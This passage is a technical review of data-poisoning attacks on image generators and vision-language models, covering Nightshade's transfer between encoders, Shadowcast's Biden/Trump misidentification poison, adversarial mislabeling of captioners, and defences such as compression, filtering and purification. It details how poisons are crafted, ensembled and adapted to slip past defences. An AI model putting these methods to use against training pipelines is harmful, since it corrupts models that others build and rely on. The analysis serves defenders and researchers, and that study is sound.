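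The closest evidence on Nightshade itself comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They further trained Stable Diffusion's encoder on 100,000 pictures. At each step a program altered the pictures to spoil their reconstruction, and the encoder learned to produce latents from which the decoder could still rebuild the originals. A penalty kept the new latents close to the old ones so that the encoder would still work with an existing generator. Nightshade easily poisoned a model with the standard encoder, but the model with the retrained encoder resisted poisoning.

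The experiment supports the view that the poison acts through the encoder. It is weaker evidence of how a poison would work on an ordinary new encoder, because this one had been trained to resist alterations. The result is good for trainers, since the extra training took only 5,000 steps and the hardened encoder reconstructed pictures slightly better than the original on most measures. A company could replace the public encoder that artists' tools rely on without rebuilding its whole model.

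### The puzzle of DeepFloyd

DeepFloyd generates an image in stages, first at 64 pixels square, then enlarged to 256 and finally to 1,024. The first stage determines whether the subject is a dog or a cat, and it learns from photographs shrunk to the same 64-pixel size.

Shrinking a photograph from 512 pixels on a side to 64 averages each block of 64 pixels into one. If an alteration typically changed each pixel by 16 steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale, and the changes were independent, the average of a block would typically change by only 2 steps. The changes in real alterations are not independent, so some would be reduced less. But F′ here is only the shrinking step, and a photograph that still looks like a dog is almost as far from the cat after shrinking as before. So τ must be close to zero for any alteration too slight for a person to notice.

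Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested how pixel models respond to altered pictures. They changed each picture to make a model's noise predictions as bad as possible, then had the model lightly edit the result by adding some noise and removing it. They measured edit quality with FID, where a higher number means worse pictures. Each budget in the table is the largest change allowed to any colour value.

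| Model | Works on | FID, unaltered pictures | Budget of 4 steps | Budget of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT (a transformer) | Latents | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

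The smallest alteration did far more damage to the latent models than the largest did to the pixel models. Xue and Chen computed each attack on the model they were testing, which favored the attacker. They also tried two stronger attacks, and both failed on pixel models. Their explanation is that a latent model's encoder can magnify an alteration as much as tenfold, while a pixel model receives it at its original size and has learned to recover images from noise. DeepFloyd's first stage edits badly even without an attack, so its score has less room to get worse, but its second stage does not have that problem.

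Xue and Chen then used DeepFloyd to remove the protection from pictures. For one protection method, the FID was 166 for unprotected pictures and 297 for protected ones. Redrawing the protected pictures with DeepFloyd lowered it to 161, but redrawing them with a latent model gave 300. Xue and Chen attribute the latent model's failure to how easily protective alterations transfer between latent models.

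In the Nightshade study, poisons made with latent models corrupted DeepFloyd 85% of the time, although all this suggests they should barely affect it. That is five points below the rate for poisons made with DeepFloyd itself, and the drop was larger for each of the other three models. The six pairings of DeepFloyd with a latent model average 84%, compared with 81% for the six pairings of different latent models. Going by the table alone, the difference between pixel and latent models does not hinder transfer.

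Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict:

- **Editing and training.** Xue and Chen gave one altered picture at a time to a finished model. Shan and colleagues trained on 200 of them, and a small but consistent effect could build up over many steps. This would account for some damage. It is harder to see how pictures that still look like dogs at 64 pixels could stop a model from drawing dogs.
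- **The limit on the alteration.** Xue and Chen capped the change to every colour value. Nightshade's LPIPS limit has no such cap, so it may permit broad, gentle shifts in colour that survive shrinking. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, found that the usual capped alterations lie mostly in the fine detail, which shrinking destroys. If Nightshade's alterations are coarser, DeepFloyd would receive more of them.
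- **The missing encoder.** Shan and colleagues do not explain what F means for a model that has no latent encoder. They may have borrowed one from another model. The success rates for poisons made with DeepFloyd are within six points of those for SD-V2 in every column, which fits that guess without proving it. A borrowed encoder would explain how they made poisons with DeepFloyd, though not why DeepFloyd itself succumbed to them.

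Xue and Chen's result has a clear mechanism, and they name the stages they attacked. The DeepFloyd column measures poisoning directly, but its result has no explanation. Until someone repeats that measurement, it is safer to assume that feature-space poisons work poorly on models that train on pixels. A good replication would add 200 unaltered dog photographs to one DeepFloyd update and the same photographs with Nightshade's alterations to another, then compare the two models. If both failed equally often, the update itself would be causing the failures.

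### Shadowcast, a poison for models that read pictures

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check on transfer, using a similar attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In one task, the researchers took photographs of Joe Biden, captioned with his name, and altered them until their features came close to those of photographs of Donald Trump. A model trained on these photographs learns to connect Trump's features with Biden's name, and later identifies pictures of Trump as Biden.

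Like a Nightshade poison, the training example pairs an accurate caption with a picture that has the features of something else. The researchers used a similar method to make it, minimizing the distance between features in 2,000 steps without changing any colour value by more than 8 out of 255. Each picture took an average of 86 seconds. They added between 5 and 200 poisons to 3,500 clean pairs and trained LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture, leaving its image encoder unchanged.

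When the attacker used LLaVA's own encoder, 50 poisons made LLaVA confuse Trump with Biden more than 95% of the time. In a second task, it mistook a car's engine warning light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. To test transfer, Xu and colleagues made the poisons with two surrogate models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose image encoders differ from LLaVA's. The attack became weaker but generally still worked. They tried each surrogate on four tasks, and success rose steadily with more poison in seven of the eight combinations. The exception used MiniGPT-v2 to try to make LLaVA describe junk food as healthy. They plot the transfer results but don't list the percentages.

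As in the Nightshade table, changing the encoder weakens a feature-space poison, and extra samples make up some of the loss. But the test favored the attacker. Two hundred poisons among 3,500 clean pairs is a share of 5.7%, almost thirty times that of 200 Nightshade samples in an update of 100,000. In one of the four tasks, the attack also had less to change, since the clean model already described playing video games as good for physical health in about half of the test pictures. And image encoders in vision-language models learn mainly to recognize what a picture shows, which may make them more alike than encoders that learn to rebuild pictures. Shadowcast therefore shows that poisons can transfer between different encoders, but not how strongly they would transfer between two image generators.

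### The laboratory's later judgement

The Chicago group later took a much less favourable view of transfer. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that feature-space poisons made for one model probably have "low impact on other models", because the attacker has to know the feature space of the model being trained. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on the Nightshade paper, which claims "strong transferability across models" in its introduction.

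The two statements are hard to reconcile. The 2025 passage cites Nightshade but reports no new measurement. It explains why the group developed a different attack, which makes the trainer's captioning program write the wrong caption, and researchers introducing a new method have an incentive to emphasize the old one's weaknesses. For the four models in the Nightshade study, twelve measured pairings with an average of 83% are better evidence than an untested remark.

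The remark may still be right about newer models. The pairings in the table involve closely related latent models and one pixel model whose result is in doubt, so they are weak evidence about an encoder with a new design. The group may also have learned things about transfer since 2023 that it hasn't published.

Nobody disputes that mismatched pairs made for one model also work on others. Wu and colleagues expect them to work on any architecture without modification, and in their tests the pairs had a 100% success rate on FLUX, a recent transformer-based generator.

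### Newer generators

Generators released since 2024, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, differ from the models in the Nightshade study in three main ways. They use transformers as noise predictors, are trained by flow matching, and have new image encoders. The change of encoder is likely to matter most.

The results for DiT in Xue and Chen's table are evidence that a transformer offers no protection by itself, since it is a transformer that works on latents and their attack damaged it badly. Flow matching changes how the trainer mixes the picture with noise and what the network has to predict:

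$$z_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\epsilon,\qquad L=\lVert(\epsilon-z)-v_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2$$

Here *t* runs from 0 to 1, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the encoded caption, as in the earlier training loss, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction from the picture to the noise. The picture enters both formulas only through its latent *z* = F(*x*), so the earlier argument about average latents still holds, and a poison that gives "dog" the latent of a cat should work as before. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) provides a useful way to test this because its victims include a flow-matching version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its poisons target textual inversion, which teaches a model a new word from a few pictures.

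The new encoders store 16 numbers in each cell of the latent grid, compared with four in Stable Diffusion 2, so they compress a picture 12-fold instead of 48-fold. With more numbers per cell, two different-looking pictures are less likely to have nearly the same features, so feature-space poisons may be harder to make. Poisons made on the older encoders might also transfer poorly, because the new encoders may not miss the same differences between pictures.

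No published experiment appears to have trained Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX on Nightshade poisons. The nearest tests concern protective alterations, which are meant to spoil attempts to edit a picture or to imitate a person or style:

- *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports little loss when alterations move between Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. In a first trial, alterations made on version 1.5 visibly degraded the output of Stable Diffusion 3, but the researchers call the result "not yet conclusive".
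- *VOID* (2026) introduces a method whose alterations, made on Stable Diffusion 1.5, disrupted two recent FLUX models. The edited pictures had drifting colours and distorted content, where older models had produced something closer to noise. Earlier methods lost much of their strength on models they were not made for, including relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- Kim and colleagues also try alterations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1.

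These tests make it plausible that a picture altered for an old encoder can disturb a new one. Poisoning is harder than protection, which succeeds if the output is ruined in any way. A Nightshade image of a dog has to make the encoder produce the features of a cat, and different encoders may represent a cat quite differently. An alteration that only scrambles the latent could still damage the model's concept of a dog, but the scrambled latents would probably differ from picture to picture. Their effects would then partly cancel in training, and the attack would lose the consistency that makes Nightshade strong.

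An attacker who expects several encoders can compute the alteration against all of them at once. The feature term in Nightshade's objective then becomes a sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert F_k(x+\delta)-F_k(x^a)\rVert_2^2$$

Wu and colleagues used this approach with eight image encoders to fool captioning programs they had no access to, and it worked far better than attacking a single encoder. The published Nightshade tests use one surrogate at a time. If the time grows in proportion to the number of encoders, using four would take about six minutes per image instead of 94 seconds. The same limit on visible change would also have to cover all four, so the image's features would probably move less far towards the cat's in each encoder. The attacker can include only encoders whose weights are public, which excludes any that a company trains and keeps private.

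## What happens when the trainer rewrites the captions

Recaptioning removes a mismatched-caption poison before training starts. The trainer discards the text that came with each web picture and has a vision-language model write a new caption from the picture itself. A cat photograph posted as "a dog on the grass" then enters the training set as "a cat on the grass", a correct example of a cat. A feature-space poison survives because the vision-language model still recognizes a dog in the altered photograph. The new caption names a dog, like the old one, and the generator still trains on the altered pixels.

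### How common recaptioning is

Trainers adopted recaptioning to get better pictures, not to stop poisoners. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe the captions behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and illustrate how poor original captions can be with a bathtub photograph whose ALT text advertises a plumbing shop. They trained generators on mixtures of original and machine-written captions, and the pictures matched their prompts better as the machine-written share rose from 80% to 95%. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, human raters judged 48% of Stable Diffusion's pictures successful after recaptioning, up from 29%.

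Wu and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 text-to-image models released between October 2022 and October 2024. They found nothing about where the captions came from for SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. Of the other ten, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 predate DALL-E 3. The remaining eight, starting with DALL-E 3, were all trained on machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, and the other six models used captioners whose weights anyone can download.

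*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes vision-language models as the industry's standard tool for rewriting captions. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-30B to write one long caption for each of 168 million pictures, and found that the choice of captioner affects the generator's quality.

Some outside text still reaches the model. DALL-E 3 trained on 95% machine-written and 5% original captions, and the training program chose between the two at random each time it sampled an image. A mismatched pair in such a set would act as a poison about once in twenty samples and as a correctly captioned image the rest of the time. If the effect is proportional to the number of poisoned samples, 1,000 planted pairs would have the effect of about 50, and an attacker would need 20,000 to match the effect of 1,000 pairs that kept their original captions.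 The captioner described in *Z-Image* (2025) also receives "meta information" about each picture, which helps it name public figures, landmarks and events correctly. If that information includes text from the web page, a false name could pass into the new caption.

### Nightshade and the BLIP captioner

Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning on Nightshade by replacing the captions in a poisoned dataset with new ones from a captioner called BLIP, then training on the result. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points. BLIP's captions for the altered photographs often still named the target concept or something related to it. Shan and colleagues had expected this because most captioners are built on alignment models, which respond only weakly to Nightshade's alterations.

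A captioner that responded to the alterations would be a better defence. It would caption the altered dog as a cat, so the generator would receive the features of a cat with the caption "cat", which is a correct example. Nightshade still works after recaptioning because the captioner's encoder extracts the features of a dog from the picture, while the generator's encoder extracts those of a cat.

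BLIP dates from 2022 and is much smaller than the captioners that trainers use now. Wu and colleagues describe Nightshade as immune to captioners, but they cite this same experiment and did not repeat it with a newer model. There are two reasons to expect Nightshade to be less effective with a current captioner, even one that still recognizes the dog. First, Nightshade's captions centre on the dog, and a current captioner would replace them with a long paragraph about the lighting, the grass and the fence. Second, long captions mention things that the original captions left out, such as, in Betker and colleagues' examples, a sink in a kitchen or a stop sign on a pavement. A dog in the background of a holiday photograph would then count as a clean example of "dog", and an attacker needs more poisons when there are more clean examples. One Nightshade run with captions from a current model would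 test this.

### Making the captioner write the wrong caption

Wu and colleagues developed adversarial mislabeling, an attack that exploits recaptioning. For example, the attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the captioner describes a dog. The trainer then pairs the picture with the false caption, creating the mismatch that recaptioning was meant to prevent.

To make "dog" produce cats, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a cat, $x_A$, and an ordinary photograph of a dog, $x_C$, and solves

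$$\min_{\delta}\;\text{Dist}\bigl(\phi(x_A+\delta),\,\phi(x_C)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\epsilon$$

Here φ is the captioner's image encoder, Dist is the distance between the two sets of features, and δ is again the alteration. ε limits the change to any colour value, by default to 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Like this report, Wu and colleagues call the dog the target concept, but they call the cat the "reference concept". They took the optimization method from earlier work on deceiving vision-language models.

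The formula closely resembles Nightshade's, with the roles of the two animals reversed:

| | Nightshade | Adversarial mislabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Picture the attacker alters and posts | Dog | Cat |
| Features it should match | Those of a generated cat | Those of a real dog |
| Encoder under attack | The generator's | The captioner's |
| Caption after recaptioning | "Dog", which is true | "Dog", which is false |
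| What a reviewer finds | A dog with a fitting caption | A cat with a dog caption |

Both attacks depend on the captioner's encoder and the generator's encoder representing the same image differently. A Nightshade image shows a dog, and the captioner responds to that dog, but the generator's encoder responds to a hidden cat. In adversarial mislabeling, the image shows a cat and the generator's encoder represents it as one, but the captioner responds to a hidden dog.

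Changing the encoder also changes which models are vulnerable. A Nightshade image has to suit the generator, while a mislabeled image should work on any generator whose trainer uses the captioner it was made for. The attacker therefore has to know which captioner the trainer uses, and for most of the documented models in the survey she could have downloaded it. But she loses Nightshade's main disguise, because the final caption doesn't match the image, and a person or an alignment filter can notice the mismatch.

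### How often the captioner gets it wrong

Wu and colleagues tried the attack on three open captioners, using pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket, which consists largely of detailed photographs. They chose 25 pairs of concepts from the 100 most common in each collection. A caption counted as a success if it named the target concept but not the destination concept, and if it matched the dog photograph better than the cat photograph according to CLIP.

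| Captioner | LAION-Aesthetics | Photo-Concept-Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The choice of pictures mattered much more than the choice of captioner. Wu and colleagues suggest that many LAION pictures show a single object on an empty background, leaving less detail to hide an alteration in.

When the attack worked, the false captions were specific, fitting the dog photograph on average 90% to 97% as well as the captioner's own description of it. Wu and colleagues tried five instructions to CogVLM, from "as few words as possible" to "the most detailed caption", and this figure stayed between 94% and 98%. This matters for current practice because a trainer who asks for long captions gets a long false caption for a poisoned image.

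Smaller alterations worked less well. With a limit of 2 steps, the captions matched the dog photograph only 60% as well as the true description did, compared with 96% at 16 steps. Raising the limit to 32 steps produced few additional successes.

### Against ordinary mismatched pairs

In the main poisoning experiments, Wu and colleagues updated pretrained models on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with 125 poisons for each of 25 target concepts. For the poisons, they used only images that had already fooled the captioner. As a control, they poisoned other copies of the models with ordinary mismatched pairs, which combined the same concept images, unaltered, with captions changed by hand.

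The attack success rate is measured by using CLIP to assign each generated picture to one of 100 concepts. A clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores about 9%.

| Generator | Pictures | Captioner | Adversarial mislabeling | Ordinary mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | LLaVA | 92% | 88% |
| SD2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 92% | 83% |
| SD2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | CogVLM | 88% | 87% |
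| SD2.1 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 90% | 86% |
| SD2.1 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 98% | 92% |
| SD2.1 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 99% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their poisons are generally stronger than ordinary mismatched pairs. On SD2.1 the altered pictures were stronger in all six comparisons, by about 6 percentage points on average. On SDXL and FLUX the two kinds were level, given that each percentage comes from 250 generated pictures and one point is only two or three of them. But the ordinary pairs left little room for improvement on those models, so a test with fewer poisons would show more clearly whether the altered pictures have an advantage there.

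They attribute the advantage to the higher training loss that altered pictures cause. Higher loss usually means larger adjustments to the weights, so the model would change more in the same number of steps. They checked part of this by running both kinds of poison through a pretrained SD2.1, and the altered pictures had the higher loss.

That check is consistent with the hypothesis but does not settle it. Part of the extra loss may come from the alteration itself, which is a texture the network has not learned to predict, and learning to predict it would not help turn dogs into cats. The captions may also differ. A captioner deceived into describing the dog photograph will tend to describe its whole scene, such as a dog running on a beach. A hand-edited caption that changes only the animal still matches the sofa and window in the cat picture. The captioner's version is wrong in more ways,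 which would raise the loss even if the picture were unaltered. Pairing the unaltered cat pictures with the captioner's false captions would separate the two causes.

### A quarter of the training set was poison

The 125 poisons for each of 25 concepts total 3,125, a quarter of the 12,500 pairs. Most of Shan and colleagues' tests attacked one concept at a time, with poison making up a fraction of a percent of the data. Sample counts from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

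The next table compares them by the share of the training set that attacks any one concept. This comparison is based on the assumption that Wu and colleagues kept the set at 12,500 pairs when they used fewer poisons.

| Poison | Generator | Samples per concept | Share of the training set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs, Shan and colleagues | Three pretrained models | 750 | 0.7% | 85% |
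| Mismatched pairs, Wu and colleagues | SD2.1 | 125 | 1% | 85% |
| Nightshade | SD-V2 | 200 | 0.2% | 87% |
| Adversarial mislabeling | SD2.1 | 25 | 0.2% | 58% |
| Adversarial mislabeling | SD2.1 | 125 | 1% | 95% |

Both studies tested ordinary mismatched pairs, which reached 85% with 750 samples in one study and 125 in the 2025 paper. These counts are nearly the same share of each study's data, so the lower counts in the 2025 paper come mostly from its small training set. Comparing 125 mislabeled pictures with 200 Nightshade images therefore doesn't show that mislabeling is stronger. At an equal share of 0.2%, Nightshade did considerably better. This would make sense if Nightshade's gain comes from its generated cats and focused captions, which the mislabeling attack doesn't use.

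The share is only a rough guide, because how often the trainer repeats each picture also matters. Wu and colleagues trained SD2.1 for 5,000 steps of 256 pictures, or about a hundred passes through the set, which is a lot of exposure to each poison.

Attacking 25 concepts at once may also have helped, since enough simultaneous attacks degrade everything a model draws. Some of the damage to "dog" in Wu and colleagues' test could come from the other 24 attacks. They write that the poisoned models' pictures often match the destination concept directly, which is evidence that the attacks had specific effects. The paper does not give failure rates for the 75 common concepts they did not attack, and those rates would show how much of the damage was general.

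### Fewer poisons, and a model trained from scratch

Wu and colleagues repeated the SD2.1 update with smaller doses. The last row applies the same assumption of a fixed set of 12,500 pairs.

| Poisons per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| Poison in the whole set | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |

Most of the effect comes from the first 50 samples, as it did with Nightshade. These counts include only pictures the captioner had already mislabeled. At the mislabeling rates above, an attacker would have to add about 137 detailed photographs, or 174 LAION-type pictures, to the training set to end up with 125 working poisons.

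They also trained one Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisons for each of 25 concepts. Poison made up 2.5% of this set, or 0.1% per concept, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. On its face this is the paper's strongest result, since the share is ten times lower than in the updates.

However, the model was barely trained. The run was 5,000 steps of 512 pictures, or about five passes through the data, and took ten days on one graphics card. The first Stable Diffusion took more than 600 times as much computing time. A model with so little training probably draws many ordinary things badly, and every unrecognizable dog counts as a success for the attack. The 9% baseline comes from the finished SD2.1, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often a clean model from the same short run fails, so it is unclear how much of the 97% is due to poison.

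### Defences and what they cost

Wu and colleagues tested defences on SD2.1 with CogVLM, using the four concept pairs on which the attack worked best. The defence that takes the fewest resources is to caption a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of the picture, then train on the original with that caption.

JPEG compression, the everyday format for photographs, defeated the basic attack completely. Many websites recompress the pictures that people upload, so some of these poisons would probably fail before any trainer tried to stop them. Wu and colleagues then changed the attack to take compression into account, and most of its strength came back:

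| Copy shown to the captioner | Basic attack: mislabeled | Basic attack: poison success | Adapted attack: mislabeled | Adapted attack: poison success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

The trainer can also filter the finished pairs. With each filter set to discard 5% of clean data, a check on picture quality caught 6% of the poisons and a check on caption quality caught 1%. A training-loss filter caught 45%. That would leave about 69 of 125 poisons, enough for a success rate above 80% according to the dose test.

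An alignment filter caught all of the mismatched-caption poisons, since it is designed to detect pairs such as a cat image with a dog caption. Trainers may already have this protection. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes large-scale recaptioning together with checks that remove severely mismatched captions. An adapted attack that also raises the alignment model's score for the false pair reduced the filter's catch rate to 6%.

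These adapted results assume an attacker who knows the trainer's defences in detail, including the alignment model. Someone posting pictures years before a company collects them does not know this. A realistic catch rate probably lies between the two figures, and a trainer can raise it by keeping her alignment model private.

Wu and colleagues considered two further defences that require more computation. One, DiffPure, cleans a picture much as noisy upscaling does, by adding noise and having a diffusion model remove it. It cut the adapted attack's mislabeling rate to 1.7%, but it also blurred detail that the captioner needs. The average CLIP score between pictures and captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the dataset dropped below 0.2, a common cut-off for training data. A generator trained on the resulting captions drew poorly, and one of its pictures of "two small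 birds" contained no birds.

DiffPure is also slow. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one Titan RTX card, or about 45 seconds a picture. Cleaning the 600 million pictures of LAION-Aesthetic at that speed would take 7.5 million hours, fifty times the computing time of the first Stable Diffusion, although the Titan RTX is an older card. Purification may now be faster and lose less fidelity. Wu and colleagues used DiffPure with its original settings, and *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a method that needs a much shorter diffusion process and causes no noticeable loss of fidelity. Its tests include an image-to-image attack of the kind used in adversarial mislabeling, but they were meant to protect a model's answers, not a training set.

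The other defence is to use several captioners, as Nvidia did for its SANA model. Three captioners describe each picture, and the program chooses among the captions using CLIP scores. When it always took the highest-scoring caption, 99% of the adapted attack's pictures were mislabeled, because the attacker had raised the false caption's score, and the poison success rate was 84%. When the choice was close to random, mislabeling fell to 38%, roughly what one would expect if the attack worked on one of the three captioners. Poisoning still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a model trained on clean pictures captioned the same way.

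### Captioners the attacker cannot inspect

Wu and colleagues' standard attack, which alters pictures so that a captioner mislabels them, succeeded less than 1% of the time on captioners it was not made for. A stronger version reached 73% on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, but only 19% on CogVLM, whose image encoder is newer and differs more from the ones used to compute the alterations. Newer captioners such as Qwen3-VL may also resist the attack, but an attacker can download that model and tailor the alterations to it.

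The stronger version also worked on two commercial captioners, with Microsoft's mislabeling 42% of the altered pictures and Google's 45%. As in the earlier results, the SD2.1 models were trained only on poisoned pictures that had fooled the captioner. They failed on the target concepts 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. These figures cover four concept pairs.

Wu and colleagues reported the problem to both companies. Microsoft replied that it had no security impact. That may be a fair judgement about the captioning service, where a wrong caption does little harm on its own, but the captions would harm anyone who trains a generator with them.
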